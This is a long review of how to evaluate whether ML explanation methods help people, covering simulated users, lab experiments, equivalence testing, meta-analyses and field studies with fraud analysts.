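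The rule can reject a useful explainer if the agent is weak or has too few examples. Chen and colleagues repeated the furniture task with LightGBM, a standard method that builds many decision trees, as the agent. After 16 examples it scored 48% whether it was given LIME, SHAP, GAM or no explanation, which suggests it was giving the same answer every time. The original agent, a neural network, scored 94.5% with LIME after the same number of examples, and LightGBM caught up after 64.

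Encoding the explanations poorly as numbers for the agent can have the same effect. In the missing-values task, each question covers many people's records, which the original agent processed separately before adding up the results. When Chen and colleagues joined the results end to end instead, accuracy with SHAP on questions of 100 records fell from 99.8% to 57.9%. Training the agent back to 99.5% took 4.5 times as many examples.

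Researchers can guard against these errors by including an explanation known to contain the answer, such as LIME in the furniture task. If an agent can't use even LIME there, as LightGBM couldn't after 16 examples, its results are not evidence against SHAP.

The rule can also approve an explainer that doesn't help people, for example because its explanations leak the answer. In forward simulation, the LIME display included the output of LIME's own linear model for the person in question, which is close to the answer participants had to give. When the agent received only LIME's weights, its gain after 1,000 examples fell from 11.3 points to 7.6. SHAP has a similar problem, because the sum of its scores can reveal the prediction. A person who only needs the output can look at it directly, so revealing it doesn't show that an explanation teaches anything about the model.

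People may also be unable to use information that an agent uses easily. The furniture agent was almost perfect with LIME, but people's scores varied widely around 69%, and Chen and colleagues believe that many participants, but not all, learned how to read it. In pilot studies, people struggled once the furniture had three or more measurements. Some also misunderstood the instructions, which the agents never read. When one version said that a positive score meant a measurement contributed to a high price, many participants wrongly inferred that increasing the measurement would raise the price.

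All this evidence concerns tasks on which at least one explainer worked. Chen and colleagues provide one comparison relevant to finding that no explainer suits a task. Agents had to judge whether a model had been trained on wrongly labelled photographs of dogs. An agent with the photograph and the model's prediction was right more than 95% of the time, while agents with saliency maps were right 50–65% of the time. In the original experiment, people had also relied on the predictions and not on the maps. However, the agents with maps did not receive the prediction, so the comparison does not measure what the maps would have added to it.

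### Explanations that work by steering people

Guo and colleagues object that measuring only the predictive value of an explanation itself misses part of its potential, because an explanation may also help people use other information better. Their example is a statement of the model's overall accuracy. The statement is the same for every applicant, so it can't help an agent tell a good borrower from a bad one. But a loan officer who reads that the model is often wrong may give more weight to what she learned when she met the applicant. Such a statement had a large effect in Lai and Tan's experiment.

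The objection is partly mistaken about SimEvals. An agent receives everything on the participant's screen, including the explanation, so an explanation that makes the other information easier to use can raise the agent's score. Even the accuracy statement can help if the researcher takes questions from several models with different accuracies, because the agent can then learn when to follow the prediction.

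The rest of the objection is still valid. An agent can't use the officer's impression of the applicant unless someone has recorded it. An agent also doesn't benefit from being reminded to look at something, because its training has already determined how much weight it gives each input. So a lender should not drop an explainer meant to direct attention just because it fails the screen. Including a statement of accuracy in a trial with people takes almost no effort, whatever the agents' results.

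### A screen for fraud analysts

In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) used SimEvals to test whether a simulation would have predicted the result of an earlier experiment on a real job, reviewing online purchases for fraud. In that experiment, Amarasinghe and colleagues found that professional analysts did no better with any of three explainers than with the fraud model's score alone.

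For each transaction, an agent received the 112 features, the fraud model's score and an explanation listing the six most important features. Each agent trained on 1,000 transactions and was tested on 500. The test measured the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions, so lower is better. TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP, and TreeInterpreter are both attribution methods for models built from decision trees.

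| Explanation | Revenue lost by following the fraud model | Revenue lost by the agent (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| TreeInterpreter | 10.2% | 7.1% (5.4 to 8.7) |
| TreeSHAP | 10.9% | 8.1% (5.2 to 10.5) |
| LIME | 16.4% | 10.3% (6.1 to 13.1) |
| None | 13.3% | 9.7% (4.7 to 12.7) |

The intervals overlap, and Martin and colleagues concluded that no explainer beat the baseline, which agrees with the experiment on analysts. This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the intervals are so wide that the simulation could have missed a gain of several percentage points. Two insensitive tests will both show no difference whether or not the explainers help.

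The ranking of explainers is also doubtful, because each row of the table covers different transactions. The agent with LIME explanations lost the most revenue, but the fraud model also did worst on that agent's transactions. Relative to the fraud model, the agent with LIME explanations cut losses by 37%, the largest reduction of the four, compared with 27% for the agent without explanations.

An agent could do fairly well on this task by copying the fraud model's score and ignoring the explanation. Martin and colleagues argue that their agents did not do this, because all of them lost less revenue than the fraud model. But the agent without explanations also lost less than the model, evidently by using the transaction's features, so the agents with explanations may have done the same.

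On individual transactions, the agents predicted the analysts' decisions no better than the fraud score did. Martin and colleagues measured how often each ranked a transaction that an analyst called fraudulent above one that the analyst accepted, where guessing gives 50%. The agents reached between 68% and 73%, and the fraud score between 70% and 73%. The simulation may help compare explainers on average, but it does not reproduce how analysts think.

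Martin and colleagues also used the agents to test a display that left out the 112 features and showed only the score and the explanation. Losses rose from 7.1% to 7.2% with TreeInterpreter and from 8.1% to 9.7% with TreeSHAP, but from 10.3% to 15.2% with LIME. An explainer might therefore save analysts reading time even if it doesn't make them more accurate. The researchers interviewed three analysts about which features matter, but did not test the shorter display on anyone.

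### Language models as users

Language models can follow written instructions and read explanations in words, so they can attempt a task after seeing a few examples, whereas a SimEvals agent needs training. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) used language models in *ConSim* to compare concept-based explanations of text classifiers. A concept here is a direction in the classifier's internal activity, and the explanation describes it with, for example, the five words that activate it most.

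The language model first receives a description of the task and, in some versions, a list of the concepts that matter for each class. It then receives example texts with the classifier's outputs. Finally, it predicts the outputs for new texts without any explanation. To score well, it has to apply what it learned earlier, because it can't get the answer from an explanation as the agents could with LIME.

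When the classes had their real names, such as "surgeon" for a biography, explanations made no detectable difference to how well GPT-4o-mini predicted the classifier's output. The model could apparently take another shortcut by classifying the texts itself and using its own label as the prediction. When Poché and colleagues replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0", explanations clearly improved its predictions.

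The simulations covered 24,560 combinations of dataset, classifier, explainer and other settings, and cost about $7. Overall, the best method for finding concepts was non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which splits a classifier's internal activity into parts that can only add up. Two other standard methods, principal component analysis and singular value decomposition, ranked below giving no explanation. On IMDB film reviews, NMF was the only method that ranked above no explanation, but it works only if the classifier's internal activity is never negative. A developer whose classifier did not meet that condition would have found no suitable method for those reviews.

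Three language models produced nearly the same ranking, but they may all differ from people in the same ways. Poché and colleagues did not test any people, and acknowledge there is no proof that people would rank the methods the same way.

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) adapted five published experiments for 14 language models and checked whether the models ranked the explanations as the human participants had. The tasks included improving a medical classifier's training data and learning a rule from explained examples. The average rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 means identical orders, 0 unrelated ones and −1 opposite ones. Individual models ranged from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini.

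These correlations are less impressive than they look, because three of the five experiments compared only three conditions. A random order of three has a one in six chance of matching the human order exactly and an even chance of correlating positively with it. Kenny and colleagues also treat the human order as certain. In the experiment on learning a rule, people scored 63.6% with counterfactuals, 61.4% with causal explanations and 59.0% with neither, and another group of participants might have produced a different order. The average also leaves out a task with short biographies, on which the language models did so well unaided that explanations had little room to help.

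Kenny and colleagues explain when a language model with the wrong scores can still produce the right order. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be people's average scores with two explanations, and let ε₁ and ε₂ be the language model's errors in reproducing them. The order is certain to survive if

|ε₁ − ε₂| < |μ₁ − μ₂|

A language model that scored 20 points above people in every condition would still rank the conditions correctly, because its error would be the same in each. But a correct ranking is not enough to decide whether any explainer fits a task. If the smallest gain worth having is five points, counterfactuals fall short, because they raise people's scores by only 4.6. If the model's error were one point larger with counterfactuals than without them, its scores would show a gain of 5.6 points, and counterfactuals would wrongly meet the threshold even if the ranking stayed correct.

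### Modelling how people read explanations

Simulating users with an agent or a language model doesn't show why people fail with an explanation that contains the answer. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) built a simulated user from the strategies people follow. They asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting a model's outputs from five features. Some students saw signed scores for each feature, as in SHAP or LIME, and others saw scores that gave each feature's importance but not its direction.

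With signed scores, all the students added up the evidence for each answer, either roughly or by counting bars. With unsigned scores, they used several strategies, such as recalling earlier cases that were similar on the most important features. Some students ignored the explanation and focused on a few features that had seemed to matter before.

CoAX turns each strategy into a formula that relies on remembered examples. An example counts for more if it resembles the present case and for less as it recedes into the past. Its weight is proportional to

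e^(−αd) / √t

where d is its distance from the present case, t is the time since the person saw it, and α is how sharply the person distinguishes between cases. An example from four minutes ago counts half as much as an equally similar one from a minute ago, and the person forgets the faintest examples entirely.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues then fitted the formulas to the answers of 335 online participants. With signed scores, CoAX assigned a typical probability of 73% to the answers participants chose, compared with 65% for the best of three standard machine-learning models. But CoAX has more adjustable parameters, and two of the three standard models fitted better on a measure that penalizes extra parameters. With unsigned scores or no explanation, CoAX did best on both measures.

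The average accuracy of CoAX's simulated participants had a correlation of 0.99 with that of the real participants. CoAX was fitted using those same participants' answers, so this result does not establish that it could predict how people would do with a new explainer. The participants were also better than average at reading explanations, because another 165 people had failed a comprehension test and did not take part.

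CoAX is more useful for diagnosis. Depending on the dataset, 22% to 35% of sessions with unsigned scores matched the strategy of ignoring the explanation, while no sessions with signed scores did. A developer who found this pattern could add the signs before looking for another explainer. Bin Rawshan and colleagues recommend using CoAX to form hypotheses and then testing them on people.

### When the simulated person changes with the explanation

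Randomly assigning people to conditions makes the groups alike on average before they see anything. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* that giving a language model the same description of a person in every condition does not provide the same protection. They argue that such an experiment is closer to an observational study, in which different kinds of people end up with different treatments.

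This happens because a language model fills in whatever the description leaves out, using the treatment as a clue. Lin and colleagues give the example of a simulated 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. The model may treat him as a serious athlete if the coach uses technical language, and as less active if the coach speaks in general terms. A difference in satisfaction could then come from the coach or from differences in the simulated man.

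The same could happen with explanations. A language model that plays a loan officer might behave like a trained statistician when given a chart of SHAP scores, and like a newcomer when given a counterfactual in plain words. Evaluators would then mistake the simulated officer's statistical skill for a benefit of SHAP.

Lin and colleagues detect the problem by asking the simulated person about things the treatment cannot have changed, such as race or citizenship. A researcher could ask simulated loan officers about their education. If 60% of those given SHAP scores said they had a degree in statistics, but 40% of those given counterfactuals did, the two groups would not be comparable. Lin and colleagues found such shifts in most of the language models they tried, in simulated opinion surveys and in conversations about books and films.

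Their remedy is to collect the simulated person's answers to further questions and add them to the description, so that the description is the same in every condition. Questions closely related to the treatment and the outcome usually reduced the shifts. General details such as income and marital status sometimes made them worse, and the remedy helped little for one model, GPT-OSS-20B. None of these tests involved explanations of a model's behaviour or a comparison with real people. Matching answers about education would make a comparison of two explainers fairer, but real loan officers might still respond to both explainers differently from simulated ones.

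## Experiments with people on simplified tasks

Simulated users can shorten the list of candidate explainers, but only an experiment with people can show whether the explainers help them. Most such experiments use simplified tasks that lay participants can do in a few minutes, such as predicting the output of an image classifier.

### Can faithfulness stand in for usefulness?

Researchers more often test an explainer's faithfulness, which requires no participants. If more faithful explanations reliably led people to better answers, many experiments with people would be unnecessary. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this link in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by setting the correctness of explanations to exact levels and measuring how well 200 online participants did at forward simulation.

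Participants saw curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. Each curve was a random zigzag with either a bump (Class A) or a dip (Class B) added at a random place, covering 15% of the curve. The zigzag had bumps and dips of its own, so participants could hardly pick out the added one unaided. A heatmap showed where the added shape was, but not whether it was a bump or a dip. For three of the four groups, the researchers moved the highlighted region sideways, so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right place. Everyone predicted the class of 20 practice curves with feedback, then 20 test curves without it, with a 50% chance of guessing each one correctly.

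| Correctness of the heatmap | Average accuracy | Participants who could describe the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy fell by 14.6 points between 100% and 70% correctness, then hardly changed between 70% and 55%. Baer and colleagues take this as a sign that people stop learning from the explanations below some threshold between 70% and 100%. They could not locate the threshold more precisely. The 85% group scored 6.6 points below the 100% group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

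Fully correct explanations helped only some of the people who saw them. Of the 51 participants in that group, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 test curves correctly, while many of the others stayed close to guessing. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule. Some participants in every group mentioned only the colours of the heatmap when asked what the AI was looking at, so they may not have realised they had to read the curve underneath.

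The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so it did not measure how much heatmaps helped, although the baseline was probably not far above 50%. It also tested only one kind of error, a highlight shifted to one side. Real explainers may instead scatter their mistakes over the whole input, and people might cope with that better or worse.

Earlier studies compared real explainers and checked whether the more faithful ones helped people more. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, found no relationship between automatic scores and how well people classified images with an AI's help. Participants often succeeded despite poor heatmaps, probably because they could recognise what was in the picture. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, found that some of the most faithful explainers were among the least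 useful. These studies can't isolate the effect of faithfulness, because the explainers also differed in how complicated their heatmaps looked, and their faithfulness scores were often close.

Baer and colleagues' results suggest that a very unfaithful explainer will probably not help with forward simulation. But a high faithfulness score is not evidence that an explainer fits a task, and a small difference in scores is a poor reason to prefer one explainer to another.

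### Huskies, leaves and foxes

Colin and colleagues' experiment is also one of the clearest demonstrations that explainers can help. They recruited 1,150 online workers and gave each one of three image classifiers to learn about; 723 of the workers passed the checks on their effort. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. Some participants also saw explanations of the five images, but nobody saw explanations of the new ones, so an explanation could not give away the answer.

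The first classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second distinguished two families of leaves that laypeople cannot tell apart by shape. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. For the huskies and the foxes, half of each classifier's answers were wrong, so participants who just named the animal would have been right half the time.

The table gives the average accuracy over the three rounds. The placebo was a map, made without the classifier, of the parts of a picture that tend to catch the eye. Grad-CAM makes a coarse heatmap from one of the network's later layers, and occlusion covers parts of the image to see how the output changes.

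| Explanation during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Placebo | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradients | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Gradients times input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

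Grad-CAM raised accuracy on the huskies by 21 points, and SmoothGrad and occlusion also helped significantly. On the leaves, only plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly, raising accuracy by eight to ten points each. Plain gradients were therefore among the best explanations for the leaves, though they helped little on the huskies. As in the SimEvals experiments, the best explainer changed with the task.

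No explainer helped significantly on the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show which part of an image the classifier uses but not which feature of that part. A highlight on the snow is enough for the huskies, because snow and fur look nothing alike, but highlighting a fox's ears does not reveal whether the classifier responds to their length, shape or colour. The researchers also found that the regions highlighted for the two classes looked most alike on the foxes, the task where heatmaps failed. Their explanation is plausible, but there were only three tasks, and many other differences between them could account for the pattern. If the explanation is right, the heatmaps lack information that the fox task requires, and a more faithful heatmap would not supply it.

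### Faults that nobody is looking for

The husky classifier's fault was easy to recognise once a heatmap highlighted the snow. But a developer often doesn't know what kind of fault to expect, and it may not be visible in the images at hand. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, describe an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis that relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of its X-rays.

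They planted signals of this kind in training images, such as a tag, a pattern of stripes or a slight blur of the background. A classifier counted as faulty if adding the signal to an image made it predict the associated class at least 85% of the time. In the experiment, 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, rated whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned only one of the two groups of participants that there might be planted signals.

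Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation, or only the classifier's predictions. The first, SmoothGrad, produces heatmaps. The second, TCAV, measures how much the classifier depends on a concept specified in advance, such as stripes. The third lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
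|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explainer led participants to reject the faulty model without a warning, and that only TCAV did so with a warning. That conclusion depends on treating a rating of 3 as a failure to reject. Unwarned participants with SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the faulty model a median rating one point lower than the sound one, while participants without explanations rated both the same. A company that used the SmoothGrad or TCAV ratings and released only models rated 4 or more would have held back the faulty model and released the sound one. But medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to give much confidence in either interpretation. The share of participants who correctly told a faulty model from a sound one would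 have been a better measure for this task.

TCAV succeeded with warned participants, but it does not help a developer who doesn't know what to look for, because somebody has to think of a concept before TCAV can test it. Heatmaps don't require anyone to choose concepts in advance, but in separate tests without participants, they often highlighted a planted tag even when the classifier ignored it, which could lead a developer to discard a sound model. Heatmaps also had trouble with the blurred background. The problem is similar to the one with the foxes, since a highlight on the background would not show that the blur mattered.

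*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a score for comparing explainers on this task and reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that some may be able to detect unknown signals. Even if their explanations contain the necessary information, it is still unknown whether a developer would notice it.

### The explanation that people liked best

In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) asked 36 computer-science students whether explanations helped them, and also tested them, which is much harder than asking. The detectors labelled short texts as written by a person or by ChatGPT, and the students had to predict the detector's label, even when the detector was wrong.

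The students first studied some texts with the detector's labels, then predicted its labels for a second set. They then saw explanations for the first set and predicted the labels for the second set again. Each student saw explanations from only one explainer. They also rated every explanation from 1 to 5, including on whether it helped them understand why the detector chose its label.

| Explainer | Accuracy before explanations | Accuracy after explanations | Average rating for understanding why |
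|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | 3.60 |
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | 3.06 |
| Anchors | 69.4% | 69.9% | 2.57 |

The students liked LIME best, but it was the only explainer that made their predictions significantly worse, by almost ten points. The small gains from SHAP and anchors could easily be due to chance. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the length of the explanations contributed to these results, because LIME showed the ten most important words while SHAP scored every word. With only 36 students in three groups, the size of LIME's effect is very uncertain. No group labelled the second set twice without seeing explanations, so the changes also include any effect of practice, although practice alone would be unlikely to make people worse.

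In this study, a test of faithfulness identified the best explainer. The researchers mixed sentences from human-written and machine-written texts, then checked whether the word an explainer ranked highest came from the kind of text the detector predicted. It did 69% of the time with SHAP, 55% with LIME and 57% with random scores. But the test could not have shown that even SHAP would bring no significant gain.

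Self-reports were also misleading in Baer and colleagues' experiment. In the groups with 70% and 55% correct heatmaps, 40% and 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although both groups did little better than guessing. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed. Participants' ratings correlated with their accuracy only in that last group, and the correlations were only 0.28 to 0.43. Rong and colleagues' survey found that explanations generally made people feel they understood a model better but had mixed effects on measured understanding.

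How much people rely on an AI doesn't show how accurate their decisions are, either. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) compared a conversational assistant that gave explanations with a dashboard, in a study where 306 people decided on loan applications with an AI's help. It found that greater reliance on the AI was not always appropriate. A bank that measured only its officers' satisfaction, or how often they agreed with the model, could easily choose an explainer that made their decisions worse.

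### Why an experiment needs two control groups

One control group does the task without explanations, as a baseline, and the other gets a placebo explanation. Any display that looks like an explanation might make people concentrate harder or follow the AI more often, as Lai and Tan's heatmap of random words did. Suppose loan officers make 70% of decisions correctly without explanations, 72% with a placebo and 73% with SHAP scores. The SHAP scores raise accuracy by three percentage points, but only one of those points comes from what the scores reveal about the model. The bank might get the other two simply by asking its officers to look at each file again.

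Some researchers use a placebo as the only control, but that can exaggerate an explanation's benefit, because a placebo can lower scores. In Colin and colleagues' husky task, participants with the placebo scored three points below those with no explanation, so Grad-CAM's gain would be 24 points measured against the placebo instead of 21 measured against no explanation. The three-point difference may be chance, since the placebo group did slightly better than the no-explanation group on the leaves task. Similarly, Baer and colleagues' least correct heatmaps may have been merely useless, or they may have drawn people's attention away from the right place. Pičulin and colleagues found that most experiments lack a baseline or a placebo, so most can't settle such doubts.

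### How to conclude that there is no useful gain

When an experiment finds no significant gain from extra support such as explanations, the support may make no difference, or the experiment may have been too small to detect one. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), for example, found that an AI's predictions improved people's accuracy at visual reasoning, but it found no significant differences between the kinds of further support it tested. Results like this are often reported as showing that explanations do not help.

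To tell these apart, the researcher has to choose, before collecting data, the smallest gain worth having. If that is five percentage points, an equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, one for ruling out a gain of five points or more and the other for ruling out a loss of five points or more. If both succeed at the 5% level, the researcher can conclude that the true difference lies between −5 and +5 points, so there is no useful gain. An easy way to run both tests is to check whether the 90% confidence interval for the gain lies entirely between those limits.

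| 90% confidence interval for the gain, in points | Conclusion if the smallest gain worth having is 5 |
|---|---|
| −3 to 3 | No useful gain |
| 1 to 4 | A gain, but too small to be worth having |
| −2 to 8 | Inconclusive |
| 2 to 9 | A gain that may or may not be worth having |
| 6 to 12 | A useful gain |

The intervals −3 to 3 and −2 to 8 both include zero, so neither gain would be significant in an ordinary test, but only the first interval justifies giving up on the explainer.

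Ruling out a useful gain takes a lot of data. If the baseline accuracy is p, the margin is d and the true difference is zero, the number of independent decisions required in each group is about

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.645 + 1.282)² / d²

The 1.645 sets the level of each test at 5%. The 1.282 gives each test a 90% chance of success, so that both succeed about 80% of the time. With a baseline of 75% and a margin of five points, the formula gives

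2 × 0.75 × 0.25 × 8.57 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,285

decisions per group. Halving the margin to 2.5 points would multiply this by four. A bank that only wanted to rule out a useful gain, and did not mind whether the explanations did harm, could drop the second test and manage with about 930.

These figures assume that every decision is independent, which would mean one decision per person. When each person makes m decisions, the required number grows by a factor of

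1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between two decisions by the same person. With 20 decisions each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so each group needs about 3,730 decisions from 187 people. If the decisions were independent, 65 people would be enough.

The correlation can be higher than that, particularly when some people learn to use an explanation and others don't. In Baer and colleagues' group with fully correct heatmaps, accuracy varied so much between people that 20 answers from one person gave only about as much information as four independent answers. If accuracy varied as much in both groups in the example, each group would need about 340 people.

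By this standard, Colin and colleagues' result for the foxes is inconclusive for at least one explainer. Participants shown plain gradients scored 0.1 points above the baseline. Each group had about 30 people, who made 21 predictions each. Even if the predictions were independent, the 90% interval would extend to a gain of about 4.6 points. Allowing for differences between people would probably raise that upper limit above 5 points.

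Bansal and colleagues' experiment with beer reviews supports a firmer conclusion because it had about 100 people per group. People scored one point lower with LIME than with a baseline that included the AI's confidence. Even if each person's 50 answers carried only as much information as four independent answers, the 90% interval for the difference would run from about −5 to +3 points, which rules out a gain of five. LIME therefore did not fit that task for anyone who needed a gain of at least five points over that baseline.

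The choice of margin can decide the result. Baer and colleagues chose ten points and found no meaningful difference between heatmaps that were 70% and 55% correct. With a margin of five points, the same data would have been inconclusive. A researcher who chose the margin after seeing the results could therefore pick one that gave the conclusion they preferred.

### What the pooled results add

A meta-analysis can detect small average effects that single experiments miss. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles on classification tasks. Across 7,706 participants, people who had explanations as well as the AI's predictions performed slightly better than people who had only the predictions. The gains tended to be larger in studies with a higher risk of bias, so the true average may be even smaller.

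Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples, but the choice between them can still matter for a particular task. If one explainer is best for one task and a different one for another, as happened with the huskies and the leaves, their averages over many tasks can be similar.

The largest reviews instead compare people working with an AI to people alone or the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. They expressed each as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of scores between people. If that spread were ten points, a g of 0.5 would be a difference of five points.

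People with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). A bank whose model is clearly better than its officers should therefore compare any explainer with letting the model decide alone, if the law allows that.

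Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference in this analysis. This is weak evidence against explanations, because the analysis largely compared different experiments, which also differed in their tasks, participants and AI quality. Experiments avoid this problem when they randomly assign which people see an explanation.

The same researchers have since automated the process. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents found and read studies of people working with generative AI, and extracted 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). This time, working with AI improved people's performance more when the AI gave an explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory because they tested many factors without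 correcting for multiple comparisons, and studies that included explanations may have differed in other ways. Generative AI can also write its own explanations, so the finding may be weak evidence about methods like SHAP.

The averages may be disappointing partly because participants rarely find out whether they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers from the 2024 review and found that only ten included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case. People who had explanations but no such feedback did worse than the better of human and AI alone (g = −0.31). With feedback as well, the estimate was 0.3, though its 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

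Explanations may help little until people have learned from experience when an explanation goes with a wrong prediction. However, none of the studies randomly varied the feedback, so something else about those ten papers could be responsible. A trial of an explainer for loan officers could test the idea by using old applications and revealing the known outcomes to half of the officers. Old applications would suit the trial because officers may wait years to learn whether a new borrower repays.

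## Experiments with professionals at their own work

Lay participants can learn to read a heatmap in a few minutes, but they can't show what it would add to ten years of professional experience. Measuring this requires an experiment in which professionals do their usual work on real cases. Two such experiments are the most instructive because the researchers reached different conclusions, even though the same three analysts checked online purchases for fraud with the same explainers in both.

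### The first fraud experiment

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested whether SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter helped analysts review purchases from an online retailer for fraud. The retailer's model scored each purchase for its risk of fraud. The retailer automatically approved purchases with low scores and declined those with high scores. Analysts reviewed the rest, so they saw mostly cases that the model was unsure about.

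The analysts worked in three stages. In the first, they saw only the details of each transaction. The second stage added the model's score, and the third added the six features that an explainer ranked highest. Half of the 1,300 transactions were fraudulent.

| What the analysts saw | Transactions | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Good sales declined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
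| Details and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| The same with LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| The same with TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| The same with SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

The analysts were most accurate without the model. Seeing only its score made them faster, but their accuracy was hardly better than guessing. Adding explanations seemed to restore much of the lost accuracy, but none of the gains over the score alone was statistically significant. The largest gain was 8.7 points, with SHAP. If we treat every decision as independent and don't correct for testing three explainers, the 90% interval for that gain is about 1 to 16 points. A company with only these results could reasonably have thought SHAP was worth installing.

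The analysts also rated each explanation. TreeInterpreter got the most positive answers, and LIME scored significantly lower than the other two on whether it helped the analysts decide faster. Jesus and colleagues suspect that LIME was too repetitive, since one feature appeared in 90% of its explanations, compared with 45% for TreeInterpreter's most common feature.

### What changed in the repeat

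Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment under conditions closer to the analysts' normal work. They kept the same retailer, analysts and explainers but changed much else.

| Design choice | First experiment | Repeat | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of frauds | 50% | 15%, the real rate | Accuracy lost most of its meaning, because approving everything would be 85% accurate |
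| Measure of success | Accuracy | Share of possible revenue lost | A clear gain in accuracy from the model's score turned out to be worth little money |
| Analysts' choices | Approve or decline | Also escalate to a senior analyst | The score more than halved escalations, and explanations did not reduce them further |
| Controls | Details only; details and score | Also random features and irrelevant features | The explainers did no better than these placebos |
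| Transactions per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 | The delay that two of the explainers caused became detectable |
| Questions after each decision | Only with explanations | In every condition | Explanations raised confidence without improving decisions |
| Interviews | None | With all three analysts | The analysts used the explanations in quite different ways |

The irrelevant features were things like the seconds in the time of purchase or the last two digits of the card number.

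| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Average time | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| The same with SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| The same with TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| The same with LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
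| The same with random features | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| The same with irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

No explainer significantly changed the revenue lost, but SHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed the analysts, by 16 and 14 seconds per transaction. The score alone had saved them 28 seconds. About 22 of those seconds came from fewer escalations, because Amarasinghe and colleagues counted an extra ten minutes for every transaction passed to a senior analyst.

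The analysts' confidence did not match their performance. They felt sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME, even though they lost the most revenue with LIME. They also rated the available information most highly with LIME, although the same three people had liked LIME least in the first experiment.

### Where the two experiments really disagree

Amarasinghe and colleagues say the first experiment found that the explainers significantly improved accuracy. It found no significant improvement over the score alone, so on that comparison the two experiments' results are closer than their description suggests. The experiments differ more on the effect of the score itself, which appeared to lower the analysts' accuracy by 11 points in the first experiment and raise it by almost 6 in the repeat.

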